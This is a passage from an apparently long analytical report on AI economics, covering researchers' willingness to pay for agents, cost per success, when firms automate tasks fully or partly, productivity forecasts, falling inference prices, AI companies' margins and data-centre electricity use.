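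At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for two working days of a junior AI researcher. But OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual cost is probably well below the list price. The researchers also don't pay for their usage, so they may run agents even when the results are worth little. The figures don't give a cost per success, because that would require knowing how many results were correct and how much staff time went into checking and fixing them.

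OpenAI surveyed 101 of its research staff about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

The answer about staff implies a rough productivity gain. Someone who would give up four people out of ten thinks six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

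Technical workers reported something close to this in METR's survey of 349 people in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month.

METR considers the salary figure weak evidence. The figure relies on an AI model's estimates of respondents' salaries, based on their employer and location, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, because their employers get most of the value of their extra work. METR suggests asking employers as well, and actually withdrawing AI access from some respondents so that the choice has consequences.

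OpenAI's question avoids one of these problems, because a team's staff and computing power belong to the company. But the trade was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells these agents. The agreement between the two surveys offers limited reassurance, because both rely on people's impressions of their own productivity, which were badly wrong in METR's 2025 trial. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers would be very reluctant to lose their agents, but they can't show what the agents' work is worth.

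### When one success is enough

A criminal who misuses a model may need to succeed only once, so the model can be dangerous even if its success rate is low. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes cost per success as a measure of danger. If an attack works in 1% of attempts and each attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to spend about $100 for each success.

In one of the security company's tests, a model broke into a simulated system in about 4% of attempts. The successful runs cost only $7.15 on average, because they stopped as soon as the model reached its goal. Including the failed runs, which lasted much longer, each success cost $965, an amount many criminals could afford.

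Cost matters less when a failed attempt has consequences. A spy who attacks one well-defended target may alert the defenders and lose the chance to try again, so the success rate of the first few attempts matters more. If a model never succeeds in a test, Irregular wants evaluators to report what they spent before giving up, because failure after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of safety than failure after $2.

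## When it pays a firm to automate all, part or none of a task

A firm may have to pay to adapt an AI system before using it, and may not have enough work to recover that money even if the system's cost per success is low. Economists therefore distinguish *exposure*, meaning that AI could do a task or speed it up considerably, from *economic feasibility*, meaning that a firm would save money by using AI for the task.

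Exposure figures tend to be large. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* cites an estimate that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of American workers. That estimate doesn't measure how many of those tasks employers would pay to automate. Some newer measures include cost. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if current technology can take over or reorganise a meaningful share of it at sufficient quality, reliability and cost. Exposure figures may therefore measure different things.

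### The first large estimate

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the work exposed to AI was worth automating. They chose computer vision, software that interprets images, because researchers understood its costs better than those of language models. They used O*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations, to pick 414 business tasks that involve looking at something, such as checking products for defects. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work had to be. Then they compared the five-year cost of a system that accurate with the pay of the workers it would replace.

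The researchers' example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's work, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year. For a typical system, the researchers assumed engineering costs of $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance. At those costs, and with the study's 5% discount rate, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even. With a bare-bones system that had free data and computing and a small engineering team, it would still need about 55.

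Across the economy, vision tasks that made up only 23% of the pay for such work were worth automating. That share rose to 49% under the bare-bones assumptions, and to 88% if firms across the country shared one system for each task. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work on its own.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they use wages and prices from 2022 and 2023. Svanberg and colleagues also considered only systems as accurate as the workers they would replace, so a firm in their study could either automate a task completely or not at all.

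### Why a firm might stop partway

In March 2026, several of the same researchers added a third option, *partial automation*, in which AI does part of a task and people do the rest. The model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) has three steps.

The first is the price of accuracy. The researchers trained an image model for new jobs in 80 setups, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of categories it had to tell apart. Each increase in data, training or size improved the model less than the one before, so a small gain in accuracy becomes very expensive near perfection.

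The second step converts accuracy into saved working time. Li and colleagues use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that grows with the number of possible answers. Let H₀ be the uncertainty before anyone has looked at an image, H₁ the uncertainty left after the AI has done its part, and H₂ the uncertainty left when a competent worker has finished, since workers make mistakes too. The share of human time that the AI saves is

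r = (H₀ − H₁) / (H₀ − H₂)

If the AI is as accurate as the worker, H₁ equals H₂ and r is 1. Suppose instead that the AI narrows 500 equally likely animal species down to 10, and a zoologist then always picks the right one. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of equally likely answers, so r is (ln 500 − ln 10) / ln 500, or 63%. The calculation assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they resolve. Psychologists have found this relationship for reaction times in simple choices, but it is less certain to hold for a whole job.

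The third step is the firm's decision. Let W be the pay for the task, v the share of the task that depends on vision, and K(r) the cost of a system that saves a share r of the time spent on that part. The firm chooses r to minimise

total cost = W(1 − vr) + K(r)

Each extra percentage point of r saves the same amount in wages but costs more than the last. The firm stops when the next point would cost more than it saves. If even a basic system costs more than it could save, the firm doesn't automate at all.

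This example uses invented prices for an entirely visual task. The last three columns show the total cost, including wages, for firms that would otherwise pay $200,000, $1 million or $20 million for the work over the system's life.

| Human time saved | Cost of the AI system | Small firm | Medium firm | Large firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 | **$200,000** | $1,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
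| 50% | $250,000 | $350,000 | $750,000 | $10,250,000 |
| 80% | $350,000 | $390,000 | $550,000 | $4,350,000 |
| 90% | $420,000 | $440,000 | **$520,000** | $2,420,000 |
| 95% | $520,000 | $530,000 | $570,000 | $1,520,000 |
| 100% | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 | **$1,100,000** |

The medium firm does best at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% costs it $70,000 and saves $100,000 in wages, but going to 95% costs another $100,000 and saves only $50,000 more. Even the last step is worthwhile for the large firm, because it costs $580,000 and saves $1 million. The small firm should leave the work to people.

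### Results for single firms and shared services

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 people they call "domain experts", who were online survey panel members with at least two years' work experience who said they knew the occupation. Respondents estimated how often workers make mistakes and how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task involves and how many possible answers each judgement has, and five researchers checked its estimates.

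If every firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of the pay for this visual work is worth automating (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). If all firms in an industry group share a system, the total rises to 96.7%. If the whole economy shares one system per task, it rises to 99.6%, which is still less than 4% of all American pay because most work isn't visual.

The 10.8% is less than half of the 23% in the earlier study, even though firms now have an extra option. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues assumed higher costs, including retraining six times a year instead of once. Their engineering cost estimates are also weak because they come from a single IBM project, which forecast time series and did not involve images. After adjustment, the estimates are $2.14 million to build the system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. When one firm bears the whole cost,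 the result depends heavily on these estimates.

How much of a task is worth automating also depends on the number of possible answers. At the industry-group scale, vision systems could take over about 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, almost all of it through full automation, because most of their judgements have ten possible answers or fewer. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on exposed tasks, but only 6% is worth automating, all of it partially, because they must distinguish about 250 categories.

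### Whether partial automation lasts

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results for single firms fit this conclusion, but those for shared services mostly contradict it. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points. In their data, firms choose partial automation mainly when they can't spread the cost of the last few points of accuracy over enough work.

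Falling costs have a similar effect to sharing. In the example above, full automation becomes cheapest for the medium firm once the price of AI systems falls by about 91%. That would take less than four years if the price halved every year, and about ten years if it fell by 22% a year, the rate both studies assume for computing.

Checking could shorten the partial stage. The model assumes a worker can continue exactly where the AI stopped, but in practice the worker may also have to check the AI's part. If that took 20% of the original working time, the medium firm's best option would cost $720,000 instead of $520,000. Full automation would then become cheapest after a price fall of only 57%, provided it needed no checking. A firm could avoid much of this checking if the AI reliably flagged its doubtful cases, but Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents often fail to do this.

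People may also keep part of the task because "full" automation in this model covers only the visual part. A truck driver inspecting a vehicle also listens to the engine and feels the tyres, which a camera can't do. Whole jobs could therefore stay partly automated for much longer than single judgements.

### From vision systems to general-purpose models

Both studies assume that a firm must train a model for its own task, which is often unnecessary with today's language models. Many of these models also accept images, so the baker could photograph a sack of flour and ask whether it looks spoiled. The developer has already paid for the training and spreads the cost over all its customers. This is close to the shared-service case, in which nearly everything was worth automating.

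Svanberg and colleagues expected their approach to hold for language models too, though they acknowledged that language skills carry over between settings better than vision skills and that firms often have plenty of text to train on. They gave two reasons why general models would not replace specialised ones. First, rising training costs might slow progress, though progress has not slowed so far. Second, developers lack firms' private data, which remains a serious obstacle. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photos of broken ones, and no general model would have learned its catalogue. A firm can now often supply such a catalogue with the request instead of retraining the model, but someone still has to prepare it and test the results.

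General-purpose models also change which costs matter. Li and colleagues treat running a vision system as almost free, whereas an agent can use many dollars' worth of tokens on one job. Fees per use rise with the amount of work, so a large firm has less of an advantage over a small one. Near-perfect accuracy is probably still very expensive, since extra attempts and checks cost money each time. The 11% figure is a poor estimate of what firms can profitably automate with current language models, but the rule for when to stop still applies.

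### Acemoglu's forecast for the whole economy

Estimates of what is worth automating also affect forecasts of national productivity. The usual measure is *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculates the gain from AI with a version of Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

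Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in Fortune (2024) that AI would meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save about 14% on each. Productivity would therefore rise by only 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.06% a year.

The 4.6% is an exposure estimate of 19.9% multiplied by the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues, so a national forecast about AI in general depends directly on the price of custom vision systems. Replacing the 23% with the 10.8% that Li and colleagues found for single firms gives a gain of about 0.03% a year, compared with 0.3% using their 99.6% for a shared service.

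In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with different inputs and estimated a gain almost ten times as large. The table uses their breakdown, which gives slightly rounder figures for Acemoglu's results.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
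| Labour's share of the value produced | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The largest change is in exposure, which triples the result. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they involve, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that a share of tasks was about the same as a share of GDP. Their 50% is easier to defend. They object that a fixed 23% implies no fall in the cost of AI for a decade, and assume a 22% fall each year instead. However, 22% is the trend for computing alone, and Svanberg and colleagues expected the cost of data and engineering to fall less predictably. With other plausible inputs, Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

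Three OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, also built on Acemoglu's method and forecast 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to the abstract quoted by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives a higher figure, based on 100,000 conversations. Claude estimated that it made the tasks about 80% faster, and from this Anthropic calculated that AI could add 1.8% a year to American labour productivity, a different measure from Acemoglu's. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later cut the estimate roughly in half after taking failed tasks into account.

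Acemoglu's figure now looks too low, mainly because it applies early prices for custom vision systems to ten years of general-purpose AI. The higher forecasts are not much more reliable, since each depends on a broad measure of exposure to AI or on an AI model's estimate of its own usefulness.

All these calculations also leave out faster research. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper and argues that even a moderate shift towards computing in research could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it leaves research out.

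Savings can also keep growing after a firm has automated a task. Jones and Tonetti point out that if a firm switches from people to machines exactly when the two cost the same, the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the sectors studied. At that rate, ten years after the switch, machines would do for about $74 what people would do for $100.

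## Whether the price of AI work will fall, hold or rise

A job that isn't worth automating this year may be worth automating next year if AI gets cheaper. Forecasts of AI prices often disagree because they concern two different prices. The *fixed-capability price* is the cost, over time, of reaching the same level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a set of science questions. The *frontier price* is the cost of the best performance available at the time. A firm that processes the same kind of invoice every year pays the fixed-capability price, while a laboratory that always wants the strongest research agent pays the frontier price. Ord's concern about the rising hourly cost of agents was about the frontier price.

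### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a given level of performance on six benchmarks up to early 2025. For each level, it found the cheapest model that qualified at each date, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. For example, GPT-4 scored 86% on a general knowledge test in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% at $0.18.

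These rates probably overstate how fast users' bills fall. Epoch AI compared prices per token and left out *reasoning models*, which use many more tokens because they write out long reasoning before they answer. The fastest declines began after January 2024, so they cover little more than a year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market. Its data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The table shows the annual fall in price for the models that offered the best value at the time.

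| Benchmark | Annual fall, all models | 90% confidence interval | Annual fall, open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too little data |

The estimate for software is very uncertain, and a value below one would mean that the price rose.

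The last column helps to explain the declines. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treated the open-weight trend as a measure of technical progress. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, which they put at 30% a year, they estimated that better algorithms cut the price to about a third each year.

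*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes Epoch AI's larger figures partly to hardware and pricing. Another cause is that developers spend more on training small models so that they cost less to run.

How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. A capability that only expensive models have today may therefore get cheaper much faster than one that cheap models already have.

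Studies that don't hold performance fixed find slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026, and estimates that prices in the cheapest tier of models halved every 1.1 years. The rate is probably slower because this year's cheap models are also better than last year's, so buyers get part of the gain as higher quality rather than lower prices.

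Token prices also don't reflect savings from using fewer tokens. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. That December GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data. Even if the newer model's tokens cost three times as much, the bill would fall by almost two thirds.

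### Why the best performance can keep costing more

Over the same period, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. The two trends are compatible. If inference gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the best performance costs ten times as much.

They also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant cost. On the science questions, roughly half of the progress was associated with higher spending. On mathematics and software, the frontier improved only 12% to 14% faster than it would have at constant cost, so higher spending explains much less of the progress there. The frontier trend is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

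A new frontier model doesn't always cost more than the last. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. These figures are for ordinary work, where buyers benefit from falling prices even when they use the newest model. The price of frontier models matters most for tasks at the limit of what models can do, where users keep adding attempts and reasoning.

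### The price of solving a puzzle

A test from December 2024 shows both prices. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy but earlier language models rarely solved. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 6 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 per additional solution. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

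On those figures, o3 was far too expensive to replace a person. A year later, ARC Prize announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of o3's cost. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% at a cost that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
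| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Over 90% | "Negligible" |

The starting price is uncertain because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle. In spring 2025 it thought the cost might be ten times higher, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The current estimate of $4,560 is based on the price of a later model, o3-pro. Depending on which estimate is right, the price fell by a factor of between 260 and 2,600 in a year.

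Even the low end is much faster than the 5 to 10 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found. One reason is that the first success used an enormous number of samples, which left a lot of room for savings. Developers also had a strong incentive to do well on a famous test, so ordinary office work may not get cheaper as quickly. Still, this kind of reasoning went from unaffordable in December 2024 to affordable within about 19 months.

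### When cheap models catch up

Even if old capabilities become cheap, a buyer may still prefer a frontier model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the value of a frontier model's lead depends on how the buyer measures performance. It compares frontier developers, whose training spending grows exponentially, with developers on a small fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but the frontier developers' computing power grows faster.

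Let P(C) be performance with an effective amount of computing power C. Starting from the same amount C₀, the small developer has aᵗC₀ after t years and the frontier developer has bᵗC₀, where b is greater than a. Cheap models catch up if

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

The gap between the two models always closes when performance has an upper limit. A success rate, for example, can't exceed 100%, so both models eventually get close to that limit and the difference disappears. If performance has no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of C.

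Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One gives the agent jobs that take a few hours, wants as many correct results as possible, and will gradually stop noticing the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the agent to take on longer and longer jobs, and will always get more from the frontier model.

The same models can therefore converge by one measure and diverge by another. Suppose two models start with a 50% time horizon of 15 minutes. The frontier model's horizon then grows fourfold every year and the cheap one's doubles. With METR's logistic curve, and an 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon, their success rates on a one-hour job would be:

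| Year | Frontier horizon | Cheap horizon | Frontier success on a one-hour job | Cheap success on a one-hour job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 77% | 50% |
| 4 | 64 hours | 4 hours | 97% | 77% |
| 6 | 1,024 hours | 16 hours | 99.7% | 92% |
| 8 | 16,384 hours | 64 hours | Nearly 100% | 97% |

The gap between frontier and cheap models on the one-hour job widens to 27 percentage points before it shrinks to about 3. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the widening can last a long time. Over a two- or three-year planning period, a buyer may therefore see frontier models pull ahead even on work that cheap models will eventually do well enough.

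In year 8 the cheap model succeeds about 97% of the time but still fails over a hundred times as often as the frontier model. A buyer who checks every result will hardly care, but one who needs failures to be very rare will still pay for the better model. Competition also gives buyers a reason to pay more, because a slightly better model may win the whole contract. The argument also assumes that new techniques spread to small developers, which secrecy could delay.

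Two tests show how much the premium can vary. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that, when agents received written guidance for each kind of task, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 at $0.89 per task and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.7 at $3.26. On cancer treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5% higher than GLM 5.1 at 5.5 times the cost. A hospital might be willing to pay that premium, since the whole evaluation cost only about $21 with Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 cost nearly twice as much as Sonnet 4.6 in the same evaluation but did no better.

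### Whether customers pay the full cost

Falling prices may not last if AI companies are selling below cost. The usual measure is *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving customers) / revenue

An AI company's main direct cost is inference for paying customers. The cost of training the next model counts as research, which gross margin excludes, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

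The best evidence comes from Anthropic's S-1, published in October 2026. American companies file an S-1 before selling shares to the public. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
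| Gross margin | 12% | 85% |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of this to an accounting charge that arose because the company's rising valuation made investors' convertible notes worth more. The operating loss is a better guide to whether customers cover the company's costs.

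The 85% margin depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs between customers and research, and the company doesn't disclose its method. But however those costs are divided, customers paid more than the cost of serving them, because Anthropic's total computing costs were 55% of revenue. The margin also leaves out fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Tom's Hardware calculates that 66% of revenue remained after those fees and marketing.

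A more serious objection is that customers mostly buy new models. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Research is therefore closer to a running cost than a one-off investment. If half of Anthropic's research spending is counted as a cost of serving customers, the margin for the first half of 2026 falls to about 55%. If all of it is counted, the margin falls to about 26%, before marketing and administration.

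In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to about $17 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, it would have made an operating profit. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, because demand exceeded its supply.

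Public figures for OpenAI are older and less detailed than Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites audited 2025 accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic spent about $2.76 for every dollar it earned that year, yet came close to breaking even within months. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are therefore a poor guide to its current finances, though they don't show that it has improved as Anthropic has.

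### The argument that prices must rise

Many critics argue that investors are subsidizing today's prices by covering AI companies' losses, and that prices will have to rise to the full cost once investors lose patience. At its 2025 volume of business, OpenAI would have had to raise prices by 160% to eliminate its operating loss. Anthropic would have had to raise them by about 4% at its volume in the first half of 2026.

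The first reply is that a company with a high gross margin earns money on each additional customer, so it can reduce its losses by growing or by spending less on research. Palazzolo makes this point in the headline of *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The sceptics had been right about Anthropic as recently as 2024, when its gross margin was minus 94% and each dollar of revenue cost almost two dollars to serve, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). Outside estimates lagged behind the change, and shortly before the filing PitchBook (2026) still put the second-quarter margin at about 44%.

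Efficiency is a second reason prices can fall without a subsidy. Anthropic told investors that its 2026 price cuts preserved its margins. Prices for open-weight models provide more independent evidence, because firms that only host a model have no research budget to recover and little reason to sell below cost for long. Those prices still fell more than fourfold a year on both benchmarks with enough data.

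Open-weight models also limit how far a supplier can raise prices. If Anthropic doubled the price of a routine task, many customers could move to a model such as GLM 5.1. This protection is weaker for the hardest work, where open models lag, and it depends on someone continuing to pay for training them. In one scenario from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), open models serve the mass market while frontier models become a premium product. By 2030 in this scenario, training one frontier model costs at least $18 billion, and matching the previous generation costs a few million dollars.

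The subsidy argument is therefore much stronger for the frontier price than for the fixed-capability price. If investors stopped paying for new models, the best performance might get more expensive or stop improving, but existing open models would still be available at roughly the cost of running them. A shortage of chips could raise both prices for a time, as Anthropic's expensive third-quarter capacity suggests, while slowing demand would push them down. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, and raises the possibility that recent price cuts could start a ruinous price war.

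### How long to wait

A forecaster who knows what a capability costs when it first appears can estimate when it will become affordable. Let C₀ be the cost of one attempt today, C₁ the cost at which AI becomes worth using, and f the factor by which the fixed-capability price falls each year. Then

years to wait = log(C₀/C₁) / log f

| How many times too expensive | Price falls 3 times a year | Price falls 5 times a year | Price falls 10 times a year |
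| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |

A reasonable rule is to allow one to two years for every tenfold drop in price needed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the slower rate to algorithms alone, so it allows for the possibility that hardware and competition stop lowering prices. For o3's puzzles, which were about 900 times too expensive, the rule would have given a wait of three to six years, but the actual wait was probably less than two. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, an essay on LessWrong, also estimates a fast decline, with the cost of a fixed score on one coding test halving about every 2.4 months, or falling roughly 30-fold a year. The rule is deliberately cautious because these declines were measured on benchmarks, and real work has missing context and other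 obstacles that cheaper tokens don't remove.

C₁ also has to allow for checking, which doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. Rearranging the earlier condition for retrying, with p as the chance of success, c as the cost of a check and h as a person's price, gives

C₁ = ph − c

For the earlier $600 job, with a 50% success rate and a $100 check, C₁ is $200. An agent that now costs $20,000 per attempt is 100 times too expensive, so the wait for its price to fall far enough is two to four years. If the check cost $300, C₁ would be zero, and the agent would not be worth using, however far the price of AI fell, until it became more reliable or easier to check.

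The rule assumes that:

- The first success was repeatable, so that p is a measured rate and not a guess from one lucky run.
- The job stays the same. If competitors' better models keep raising the standard, the buyer pays the frontier price, and waiting may not help.
- Someone keeps selling the capability. Gundlach and colleagues saw the lowest price of some old models rise when cheap suppliers stopped offering them.
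- Wages for the job stay roughly constant, and the supply of chips and electricity grows fast enough that shortages don't cancel the savings.

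## Whether electricity, chips and investment can keep growing

AI can keep getting cheaper only if the supply of chips and electricity keeps up with demand. One chatbot answer uses very little electricity, but data centres together use about as much as Germany generates, and their consumption is growing fast. Low electricity use per answer is therefore poor evidence that the growth can continue.

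### Energy for one use

A *watt-hour* is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. Google researchers measured a median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant, less than a television uses in nine seconds (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). This figure covers the AI processors, the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling. Counting only the active processors gives 0.10 watt-hours (Bahi, *TokWatt*, 2026), so published figures can differ greatly depending on what they include.

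Bahi collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment as far as possible. The table gives the typical values.

| Use | Watt-hours | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1 to 34 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3 to 944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60 to 290 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200 to 5,900 |

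The figure for short answers is fairly reliable, since five independent estimates for ordinary chat services differ by a factor of only 1.8. The agent figures are much less reliable because they come from two people who counted the tokens in their own logs and multiplied the counts by an assumed amount of energy per token.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code over eight weeks. These led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, because an agent calls it again at every step. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives his estimate that this used 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt. About 96% of the tokens were earlier text that the agent was rereading, and no AI company has disclosed how much energy that takes. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates 41 watt-hours for a typical session. Hausfather's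 estimate is 600 watt-hours, but his sessions used about 17 times as many tokens.

Direct measurements of AI agents' energy use are rare. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a measurement for an open-weight model repairing software. The graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, used only about 56% of the machine's energy, so an estimate based on them alone would be far too low.

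### Electricity as a share of the price

On a typical day Couch's agents used about 1,300 watt-hours, and the tokens cost $15 to $20. Data centres paid about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a study from 2024. With $17.50 as the daily cost of tokens, electricity's share of the price is

1.3 kWh × $0.087 / $17.50 ≈ 0.6%

If Couch's agents used five times as much energy, electricity would still be only about 3% of the price. It is a larger share of the supplier's costs. If serving a customer costs 15% of the price, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, electricity makes up about 4% of that cost even without the fivefold increase.

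If electricity prices doubled, what users pay would therefore hardly change. A shortage of electricity could matter much more, because some chips would have no power and customers would have to compete for the remaining capacity.

### Electricity for all data centres

Bahi's rule for scaling up is that a billion people who each use 24 watt-hours a day have an average demand of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Twenty short chat answers a day per person would need about 0.3 gigawatts. Adding ten agent tasks a day per person would raise demand to 63 gigawatts, roughly the average for all the world's data centres in 2026. Demand on the grid therefore depends far more on how widely agents are used than on how many people use chatbots.

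The usual source for worldwide data centre electricity use is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the IEA, puts consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and projects 950 by 2030. In November 2026 the agency put the 2030 figure at about 1,000. That would be about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 1.5%.

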